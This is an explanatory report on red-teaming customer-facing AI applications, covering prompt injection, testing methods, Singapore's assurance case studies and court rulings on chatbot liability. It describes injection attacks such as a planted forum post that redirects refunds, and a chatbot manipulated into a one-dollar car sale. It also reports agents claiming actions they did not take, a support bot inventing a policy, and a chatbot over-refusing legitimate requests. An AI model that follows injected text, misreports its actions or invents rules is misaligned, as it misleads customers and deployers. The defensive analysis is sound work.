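# Red-teaming customer-facing AI applications in production

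## What does it mean to red-team a customer-facing AI application?

Red-teaming is the adversarial testing of a system, by people or programs, to find its failures before someone else does. A customer-facing AI application is one that the public or a firm's customers use directly, with no employee in between, such as a shop's support chatbot, a city's question-answering page or an airline's booking agent. The deployer is the organisation that offers the application to its customers. A different company often makes the application's language model, which generates answers by continuing a text with likely next words.

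The term comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having teams play the attacker against classified systems. Few people in AI knew the practice when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

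### One message through a booking agent

Suppose a customer logged in to an airline's website writes in the chat window that she wants to move her Friday flight to Saturday and asks what that costs. Several pieces of software lie between her message and the reply, and each can fail on its own.

Her question first goes through an input filter, which it passes. The filter is a type of guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model that blocks or changes its inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, lists the common kinds: a classifier that flags off-topic questions, another that looks for manipulation attempts, and plain rules such as a length limit.

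The application then places her words below the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model. Customers normally do not see this prompt. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on simulated customer service, includes a plausible system prompt for an airline's agent. The agent may book, modify and cancel flights and handle refunds. Before it changes the booking database, it must list the details and obtain an explicit yes. It must deny requests that break the policy and transfer the customer to a human when a request is outside its powers.

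Next, the application searches the airline's help pages for passages about flight changes and pastes the best match, say a page of fare rules, into the same text. Engineers call this step retrieval. The model then receives the instructions, the fare rules and the customer's question together.

The model may answer with a reply or with a tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. The ability to call tools makes the application an agent. Here the model first calls a tool to get the booking record. The booking system returns the record, the application adds it to the text, and the model runs again. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this loop as typical of agents. The record shows a changeable fare with a fee of 60 euros. The model writes a reply that quotes the fee and asks for confirmation, and once the customer agrees, a second tool call moves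 her to Saturday. An output filter scans each reply for problems such as other passengers' personal data before the reply appears in the chat window.

Real designs look much like this. VentureBeat's *OpenAI open sourced a new customer service agent framework* describes an airline support demonstration whose code OpenAI has released. One agent sorts incoming requests, others handle seat changes and cancellations, and guardrails block off-topic questions and attempts to expose the system's instructions.

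A wrong look-up can expose a passenger's data, and a wrong booking change can make her lose her flight. OpenAI advises deployers to rate each tool by factors such as whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and to pause for a check or a human before a risky call. By default, the guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit run at the same time as the model and interrupt it when they detect a breach. A tester would want to know whether a booking change can go through before the guardrails interrupt the model.

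The tester also has to check what the agent did, not only what it said in the chat. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for automated red-teaming tools, stresses that an agent's claim to have done something does not prove that it did. An agent may say "Your flight is changed" when the booking is untouched, or change a booking without mentioning it in the chat.

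### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It is direct if the user types it. For example, a passenger with a non-changeable ticket writes something that resembles a notice from the airline waiving the rule, and the agent moves the flight. It is indirect if someone else puts it in material the model reads. If the airline's search covers a customer forum as well as the help pages, a fraudster can post a sentence there that makes the agent give out the fraudster's phone number as the refund line. The next customer who asks about refunds then loses money, even though she typed nothing unusual. NIST draws the same distinction, describing indirect attacks as mounted by a third party and in many cases harming the primary user.

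Indirect injection is a practical concern. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that after twelve months of testing deployed agents, Microsoft's AI Red Team found that injection through outside content was still the most reliable way to gain a first foothold. The summary does not separate tests on live systems from tests on copies.

Older software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which programmers have largely eliminated. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no equivalent separation exists inside a language model.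 The model gets one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks the fare rules as binding and the forum post as only information.

Developers add labels that mark which part of the text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but finds that they create no hard security boundary. An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggests that this is because the style of a text can outweigh its label. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on passages that were identical except for their labels. Then they labelled a whole conversation as user text, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe still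 rated those passages 85% reasoning and 2% user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data in a test set-up, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least role confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Imagine a detector that sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

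½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations, to 1, when the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still errs one time in twenty. Only complete separation brings the error to zero, and the word "refund" enters the model as the same string of numbers whether the airline or a fraudster wrote it. In the deeper layers, where context has altered each word's representation, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, so the proof is less conclusive there. Nor does it give a frequency. An injection that works once in a million attempts satisfies the theorem as well as one that works every time.

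Checks outside the model don't have this limit. If the booking system blocks changes to a non-changeable ticket, no wording in the chat can change it. David C recommends this kind of safeguard and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. On that view, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The airline's risk depends heavily on whether those tools can access only the logged-in customer's bookings or everyone's.

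### Red-teaming and other kinds of testing

An airline would test its agent in several ways before and after launch, and red-teaming covers only part of that testing. Functional testing checks that the agent does its job, for example that a customer with a changeable ticket who asks for Saturday gets a Saturday booking with the right fee. Benchmarking runs a fixed set of tasks and scores the results for comparison, for example to see which of three models completes the most of the same fifty booking requests. Penetration testing looks for a way through the surrounding software, such as an outdated component that lets an intruder reach the booking database without persuading the model of anything. A red team tests whether anyone, by any route, can get the agent to move a ticket against the rules or reveal a stranger's itinerary.

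Benchmarks make it easier to compare models, but they measure harms that their makers already had in mind. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work in Microsoft's AI Red Team, explains that red-teaming takes much more human effort but can find new kinds of harm, or harms specific to one application.

The same material can serve both purposes if the tester changes what counts as a failure. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) adapted τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, which scores a simulated airline agent by comparing its tool calls with the correct ones. They kept the 20 of 50 airline tasks in which the customer's request would break the airline's policy, and relabelled them so that the test looked for the forbidden action. An agent that attempts a forbidden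 cancellation but makes a malformed tool call fails the original test and passes the relabelled one, because the attacker didn't get the cancellation.

The distinction between red-teaming and penetration testing is less clear. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI application with an outdated component. An attacker could use a specially made file to exploit that component and gain access to internal resources. Any penetration tester would recognise the flaw, which did not involve the language model. They include the case because a team that tests only the AI features will miss weaknesses that a real attacker would use.

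### Microsoft's scheme, and the customer who means no harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe what they find using a scheme with five parts. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. Tactics and techniques are the stages of an attack and the methods used in each. The weakness is the flaw that makes the failure possible, and the impact is the harm that follows. The table applies the scheme to two failures of the booking agent.

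| Part of the scheme | The planted forum post | The outdated help page |
|---|---|---|
| System | The booking agent, including its search of the forum | The booking agent, including its search of the help pages |
| Actor | A fraudster who never opens the chat window | A customer in a hurry |
| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection | None: she asks whether she can change her ticket free of charge |
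| Weakness | The model follows text that it should only consult | Retrieval returns an old page, and nothing compares the answer with the fare record |
| Impact | Customers call a false refund line and lose money | She relies on a promise that the airline did not mean to make |

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, although it comes last in the scheme, and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. An airline would first list the outcomes it could not accept, such as showing a customer a stranger's itinerary, before anyone thinks about how to word clever prompts.

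Most people would not call the right-hand column an attack, but the scheme deliberately includes it because the actor may be an ordinary user. Microsoft's team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker has to work for it. Testers tend to neglect such users. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the specific user and the context of use.

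The simulated airline shows how much this can leave out. Nakash and colleagues tested it with a simulated customer who asked for something forbidden without any strategy, and with a team of attacking programs that studied the policy and planned what to say and what to hold back. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the simple requests obtained the forbidden action in 42.5% of runs and the planned attacks in 70.0%. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, but a large part of the failure in this test required no trickery.

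### Where a test takes place

An attack can reveal different things depending on which version of the agent receives it. Engineers are still changing the development copy, which may be no more than the model with a draft system prompt and no working tools. A staging copy is set up like the live system but is closed to customers and usually holds invented data. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform recommends red-teaming in this kind of setting, a non-production environment with production-like resources. Foundry's own automated red-teaming tool uses mock tools that, according to the documentation, return synthetic data but do not imitate the behaviour of real ones. A mock booking tool could supply an invented reservation, but it could not show whether the airline's real system would have refused the change.

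Outside researchers usually have no access to a staging copy, but they can build a replica of a deployed system and test that without touching the original. The replica's value depends on how much of the original they can reproduce, and the airline's system prompt and internal checks are normally hidden from them. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing ten open-source applications and running the real code on their own machines. They replace the outside services, using an emulator for Gmail and a simulated backend for a stock-trading service. τ-bench is further removed from practice because it simulates an airline with an invented policy and invented passengers, and does not replicate a deployed system.

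Production, or the live system, is the version that customers use, with real data and real effects. If a tester persuades the agent there to give away seat 14C, a customer may lose that seat.

### Why the model alone is not enough

The airline might use the same model in the booking agent and in a simpler chatbot that answers baggage questions and has no tools. An injection that makes the chatbot give a bad answer may make the booking agent change a booking. Bullwinkel and colleagues report from their own operations that applications built on one model can be vulnerable to very different attacks, and that an attack developed against the model alone may not work on the finished product.

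The available measurements come from coding and general-purpose agents, not customer service, but they support the same conclusion. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested the model Kimi-K3 inside two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Attacks meant to leave something behind that outlasts the task succeeded in 67% of attempts in Codex and 33% in Claude Code. Attacks meant to destroy data or files succeeded in 29% of attempts in Codex and 4% in Claude Code.

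Changing the application can also change which attack route is the most dangerous. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested the model Sonnet 4.6 in two agent frameworks. In OpenClaw, malicious instructions succeeded more often through add-on skill files (55%) than through email (45%). In Nanobot, they succeeded more often through email (62.5%) than through skill files (50%). A team that had tested only OpenClaw would have prioritized the wrong route in Nanobot. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) attributes such differences to what the framework adds around the model, including the model's access to tools and the number of steps it carries out in a row.

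A booking agent's versions of those additions are its help-page search, its filters and its connection to the reservation system. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red-teaming for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the systems around them. That neglect matters to an airline because it cannot tell from a model maker's safety scores whether the fare check is built into the booking system or only written in the system prompt.

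## Which deployed applications are red-teamed in practice?

Two public counts give a partial answer. By Microsoft's published count, about three quarters of what its own red team tested up to October 2024 was finished software rather than bare models. In Singapore, a government-backed programme that pairs companies with outside testers has published 30 case studies since 2025. About three in ten concern applications that the public or a firm's customers use, and most of the others concern tools for staff.

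### Microsoft's products

Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. They distinguish models, which usually run on a cloud server for other software to call, from systems, which build a model into something people use. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the shares as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (add-ons to existing programs) and 15% copilots (assistants that work inside a program). Systems therefore make up 76% in total.

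These categories don't show what share of the applications is customer-facing, because an app in the 45% could be a chatbot open to anyone or a tool for a client's accountants. The figures also come from a software maker testing its own products, whereas a shop that puts a chatbot on its website may have no red team. The count is now two years old, so it excludes every agent Microsoft has released since.

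In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. Since then it has increasingly looked for harmful content too, although it still tests for data theft and similar attacks.

### Singapore's pilot and its successor

In February 2025, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its non-profit arm, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May, they had paired 17 AI deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

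The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already live, though seven were in beta or open only to a limited group. Five of the applications were for the public or customers, ten were for specialist staff, and two were for all of an organisation's staff.

It is less clear how many of the 17 applications were red-teamed. The AI Verify Foundation's summary of the pilot lists red-teaming as one of several techniques, alongside non-adversarial simulation, ready-made benchmarks and test data written for the particular application. The five risks that testers examined most were accuracy, content safety, unfair bias, reputation and regulatory compliance. Resistance to manipulation is not among them, so 17 is an upper limit on the number red-teamed.

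In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Its voluntary guidance lists four baseline risks: hallucination (made-up facts), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The sandbox added 13 case studies in 2026, bringing the total to 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

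Nine of the 30 are clearly customer-facing. The AI Verify Foundation does not consistently label them as such, so this count is based on the descriptions in its recap, reports and *Case Study Compendium* (2026).

| Year | Application | Organisation behind it | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Assure.ai customer service chatbot | Fourtitude.ai | AIDX Tech |
| 2025 | Public road-safety chatbot | Unnamed multinational insurer | Verify AI |
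| 2025 | HealthHub AI conversational assistant | Synapxe | AIDX Tech |
| 2025 | Scam and fact-checker | CheckMate | Advai |
| 2025 | AskMax concierge chatbot | Changi Airport Group | PRISM Eval, Guardrails AI |
| 2026 | Multilingual customer support chatbot | Fourtitude.ai | Dynamo AI |
| 2026 | Retail customer service chatbot | Unnamed retailer | Vulcan |
| 2026 | Career guidance chatbot | NCS | AIQURIS |
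| 2026 | Emotional-support chatbot for children and youths | MangaChat | AIDX Tech |

On this count the customer-facing share barely changed, from 5 of 17 (29%) to 4 of 13 (31%). The 2026 figure would be higher if it included products sold to professionals, such as the Singapore Academy of Law's legal search or Earlybird AI's accounting app, whose users are customers in a sense. It excludes them because the pilot evidently counted similar products, such as Tookitaki's assistant for anti-money-laundering work, as tools for specialist staff.

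It is unclear whether two other applications are customer-facing. Job seekers may see the match signal that AIDX tested for the recruitment site Jobstreet, and members of the public may use AGILTrust, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* describes as a platform for detecting misinformation. Counting both would raise the share to 6 of 13, or 46%, but even that would be weak evidence of a trend with so few cases.

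The nine customer-facing applications mostly answer questions. CheckMate's fact-checker works as an agent, but none of the nine descriptions mentions a tool that can change a customer's order, account or booking. The agents in the 2026 group work in hiring, accounting and management reporting. The series has no application like the airline's booking agent.

### Retail and utility support

Assure.ai is the support chatbot described publicly in the most detail. Fourtitude.ai, which builds IT systems for telecoms companies, banks, utilities and government agencies, developed it for clients who need to answer customers' or citizens' questions about opening times, accounts and bills. It uses Anthropic's Claude and, like the airline's agent, has an input guardrail and a retrieval step.

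Fourtitude had three priorities for testing its chatbot: racial, cultural and religious harmony, accuracy, and ease of use. AIDX Tech, a Singapore startup that sells AI testing, examined only the chatbot's handling of race, culture and religion. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* reports that Fourtitude feared a model developed overseas might not know South-East Asian laws and customs on these subjects.

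Fourtitude supplied 68 test questions on 34 sensitive topics: 11 racial, 10 religious, 9 cultural and 4 about general safety. AIDX first put the questions to the chatbot unchanged. It then applied ten attack methods to each question, including some that try to divert the chatbot from its task, which produced 680 adversarial cases. AIDX's platform scored the answers automatically, and experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low scores. They would not have seen an offensive answer that the platform mistakenly scored as safe.

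AIDX also ran the same cases against the underlying model alone. The foundation reports that the chatbot's added safeguards improved safety, but its chart is a "disguised illustration" of the results, so the size of the improvement is unknown. AIDX sent its questions through an API, with Fourtitude's permission. The foundation does not say whether any client's customers were using that version of the chatbot at the time.

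The testers had trouble deciding what counts as a successful defence. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended failure. A chatbot that refuses every question containing the word "mosque" does well on that measure, but it fails a customer asking whether the branch next to the mosque is open.

Fourtitude returned for a second test, this time with Dynamo AI. The test covered hallucination, data disclosure, undesirable content and adversarial prompts, and added sensitivities about politics and royalty to the racial and religious ones. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025), the two firms concluded that a deployer cannot copy guardrails from one setting to another.

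In 2026, Vulcan tested a simpler retail chatbot that answers only from a company's approved FAQ list. Fourtitude's intended clients include utilities, but no case study in the series names a utility as the deployer.

### Banking and insurance

Several of Singapore's case studies involve banks, but the tools tested were all for employees rather than customers. PwC tested an internal question-answering chatbot at UOB and a program that drafts client emails for Standard Chartered's relationship managers. LatticeFlow tested an investment tool for relationship managers at an unnamed wealth management firm. In 2026 Vulcan tested an internal chatbot for the technology arm of Kasikornbank in Thailand.

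The one public example in insurance is a multinational insurer's road-safety chatbot, which Verify AI tested for hallucination and with automated red-teaming. The testers could see only the chatbot's final answers, not the documents it had retrieved, which made it hard to find out why it had made something up (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The test therefore resembled what an outsider could do, although the insurer took part. Road safety is also somewhat removed from an insurer's core business, and a false answer about it may be dangerous but does not decide a claim.

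### Health information

AIDX tested HealthHub AI, the assistant on Singapore's public health portal, for Synapxe, the national health technology agency. One lesson the AI Verify Foundation (2025) lists is that fixed or universal sets of test questions could not capture the context of a real application.

A later AIDX test, of MangaChat's chatbot, has a fuller public description. The chatbot helps children and youths, mainly aged 7 to 17, talk about their feelings. It is not a medical service or a crisis line, but it suggests where to find help when it detects distress. The AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* lists the risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. MangaChat had specific reasons to worry about each. For example, a child may take invented advice at face value, and a trick that gets unsafe content out of the chatbot can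 spread quickly among schoolmates.

A conversation with MangaChat's chatbot has up to four stages: opening talk, a structured questionnaire, an assessment and, if necessary, a crisis response. AIDX chose which risks to test for at each stage. It tested for hallucination in the opening talk and the crisis response but not in the questionnaire or the assessment, which mostly follow set questions. For the crisis response, it entered suicidal thoughts phrased in different ways and compared the replies, because a child who hints at suicide needs the same help as one who mentions it directly.

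AIDX tested the chatbot without access to its internals, using 1,070 benchmark prompts as well as adversarial ones. A language model (an "LLM judge") scored the answers to decide whether the chatbot had failed, and people reviewed all the results because the judge was less reliable on emotionally complex replies. The foundation published no scores and does not say whether the tested version was live.

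NORC, a US research organisation, red-teamed THIA, its health assistant for people who care for older adults, before study participants used it. According to NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), five staff members from outside the project submitted 28 prompts. THIA always declined to give diagnoses or medication advice, but it repeated users' names after they had disclosed a crisis, so NORC added a filter to stop that.

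NORC also reports zero hallucinations, but 28 prompts are too few to support much confidence in that result. An assistant that hallucinated in one answer out of ten, independently each time, would still produce no hallucinations in 28 prompts about 5% of the time. THIA is also a marginal case of a deployed application, because NORC uses it only in research studies.

### Public services

The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, internally tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that helped users find business and trade information, before opening a pilot in November 2024. Staff found successful jailbreaks, which are manipulations that get a model to produce inappropriate or harmful content. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team strengthened the guardrails in response. The team also worked with the government's Incubator for AI and AI Safety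 Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

The Government Digital Service gave no figures for how many attempts succeeded before or after the changes. It acknowledged that jailbreaks remained possible and planned to monitor the pilot for them. It also assured the public that everyday users were highly unlikely to see harmful content. That assurance about jailbreaks does not show how often the chatbot answers honest questions incorrectly, which may matter more to a business owner.

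Journalists at The Markup tested New York City's live business chatbot from outside, as any resident could. Among other errors, it told them that businesses could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. A city spokesperson replied that users were told on the site that the chatbot was a pilot and that they should check its answers, but a shopkeeper who refused cash on its advice would still have broken the law.

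Graduates and people who have lost their jobs use Singapore's career guidance chatbot to make decisions about employment. NCS, the IT company that deployed it, tested it with an outside assurance firm, AIQURIS. They used simulated conversations under production-like conditions, which suggests a staging copy. NCS's *Assuring trustworthy AI* (2026) ranks possible failures by their consequences, so inventing details of a government programme counts as far worse than using an overly informal tone. The account explains the method but gives no results.

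### Travel and voice lines

The Singapore series includes one travel application, Changi Airport's AskMax, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes as a chatbot for airport-related queries.

None of the AI Verify Foundation's case studies covers a customer phone line. *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes the only voicebot in the series, which medical students at Nanyang Technological University use to practise empathy and gathering information. A customer phone agent could also fail in other ways, such as mishearing a booking number or accepting a caller's claim to be someone else. The case studies therefore offer no evidence on how well testers find such failures.

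### Why the public record is skewed

Singapore's case studies are unusually open about who tested what, but they leave out the results. Participants agree to publish limited details, and the results stay with the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks for the regulator to receive them, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). Readers can therefore learn that AIDX sent 680 adversarial cases to Assure.ai, but not how many succeeded. These terms probably persuade more firms to take part.

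The programme also requires each application to add something to the foundation's body of knowledge, such as an industry or risk that the pilot did not cover. The owner of an ordinary shop chatbot would find it harder to qualify after the pilot. The customer-facing share of about 30% therefore reflects the programme's choices and is not an estimate for all the applications that companies test.

One deployer, the property company City Developments, did allow its chatbot's failures to be published. Managers use the chatbot to query business data. Before launch, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested it for the company in what the AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* calls a secure production environment. The chatbot generally resisted direct attacks, but an indirectly worded question, asked after several legitimate ones, could get it to confirm data that the user had no right to see. After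 the company fixed this, a retest found that the chatbot had begun to refuse legitimate requests to explain its reasoning.

The foundation published less about the results for Assure.ai and MangaChat than about those for CityInsights, perhaps because CityInsights is internal. Only the company's managers can open it, so outsiders cannot try a published weakness on it. Publishing a public chatbot's weaknesses could help attackers and embarrass the deployer in front of its customers.

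Firms that sell testing have an incentive to publicise their work when it reflects well on them. DLA Piper's *AI legal red teaming for retail companies*, a law firm's brochure, advertises work on an unnamed Fortune 50 retailer's first consumer-facing chatbot and credits the firm with helping to find key vulnerabilities. In finance, Aveni (2026) announced that it had completed a pilot of its agent-testing product in a sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Such announcements are evidence that companies buy these tests, but they are a poor guide to how often the tested systems fail, because a vendor has little reason to publicise a test that found nothing or a client that ignored the findings.

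Academic researchers and journalists publish failures more freely, but they can test only the applications they can access. The academic tests in the previous section therefore used open-source applications and a simulated airline, and The Markup examined a city chatbot that was open to everyone. A bank's chatbot that shows account balances requires a login, and an outsider who attacked it could end up with a real customer's data.

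Some of the applications that could harm customers most directly have the least public evidence of red-teaming: banking chatbots with account access, insurance claims chatbots, phone agents, and support agents that can issue refunds or change orders. Their deployers may well be testing them. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* states that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, where outsiders cannot count it.

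## Why test customer-facing systems first?

A company with a dozen AI applications and a small testing team has to decide which one to attack first, and companies often start with those that customers use. The arguments for this concern access, liability, publicity, customers' data and money, the lack of employee review of the answers, and the ease of testing through a chat window. Some of these arguments apply to only some customer-facing applications, and others apply equally to staff-only tools.

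### Anyone can reach the system

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, manipulated its live chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot added that the offer was legally binding. The car's base price was $53,659, and the dealership refused the deal, WardsAuto reported. Screenshots spread, and more people came to try the chatbot.

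Fullpath, the startup that supplied the chatbot, had logs of what users typed. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to get silly answers and wrote that 99% of them failed, which leaves about 30 that worked. But the company said in a statement in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* that it had thwarted all of the more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat. Both accounts can be true if "hack" means obtaining the dealership's data, which apparently nobody did.

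An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed at least once against a system that receives thousands of attempts. If an attack works once in a thousand independent tries, a tester who sends 100 messages will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the public sends 3,000 such messages, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A tool that only forty employees can open is unlikely to receive that many hostile messages in a weekend.

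A real customer of the parcel firm DPD did this sort of thing a month after Horwitz wrote that real shoppers don't. Ashley Beauchamp was trying to find a missing parcel, and DPD's live chatbot could neither tell him anything about it nor pass him to a human, according to International Business Times' *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. He grew frustrated and began to experiment, and the chatbot ended up swearing and calling DPD the worst delivery firm. Fortune (2024) reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chatbot. Beauchamp did provoke the chatbot, but he probably wouldn't have if it had been able to transfer him to an employee.

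In April 2025, the support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, invented a company rule without anyone provoking it. Some users had found that they were logged out whenever they switched devices. One asked support why and got an email from "Sam", which was the bot, saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a "core security feature", as eWeek quotes it. Users reportedly cancelled subscriptions before the cofounder Michael Truell corrected the answer on Reddit, according to Fortune.

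Public access brings in pranksters, annoyed customers and people with ordinary questions, and a red team that imitates only the pranksters would have missed Cursor's problem. This access is a good reason to test customer-facing systems before internal tools, but a weaker one than it looks, because outsiders can also reach an internal agent that reads their emails or support tickets.

### The deployer answers for what the chatbot says

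Cursor posted a correction after its AI support bot invented a policy. Air Canada refused to honour a wrong answer from its chatbot, and the dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes what happened.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred requests after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought a ticket out and later a ticket back at the normal price, and applied for the refund within a week. After almost three months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted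 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

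The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it described the terms without supplying a copy. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

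PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* says this ruling established that companies are liable for what their AI systems state on their behalf. A small-claims decision in which the defendant left out key evidence is weak support for such a broad claim. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month ChatGPT came out, so it may well have been an older type that returns prewritten text.

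Moffatt won against Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care to be accurate. The decision mentions no evidence of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. The airline might have had a better defence if it had shown that it regularly compared the chatbot's answers with its fare rules.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany left less room for such a defence when it ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company. Its managing directors are known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked directly whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's live chatbot said they were. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification, and the company's website had not claimed that they did.

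Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The law firm Härting explains that the court instead asked whether the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify showed that it had this influence when it added an instruction and a keyword filter after a consumer association complained, and the false answers stopped. The court therefore treated the answers as the company's own conduct. It added that patients were bound to ask about qualifications and that Aesthetify could have prevented the false answer before launch.

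The judges did not decide whether a company is also liable for a false statement that a user provokes with leading questions, which make up much of a red team's work. For now, the ruling gives a stronger reason to test with honest questions than with manipulative ones. The judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

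DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as a possible trend towards holding companies effectively strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. The firm had found no similar US decision by June 2026, but a California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts that one of them had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Like Air Canada, Google argued that users could check the sources themselves, but the court rejected this argument, DW reported. Google has announced an appeal. A search summary is not customer support, but *If an AI Chatbot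 Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the ruling as the kind of accountability AI needs.

A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system has no legal standing to make binding promises and that the developer had not authorised it to make any. Gowling WLG reports that liability for such errors in China depends on fault and that neither side appealed.

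Rivers and the Hangzhou court both denied that a chatbot is a legal person, but Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot's promise bound nobody. One likely reason for the difference is that Liang sued the maker of a general chatbot over facts about someone else's university, whereas Moffatt had asked an airline about its own fares. Deployers are usually in the airline's position.

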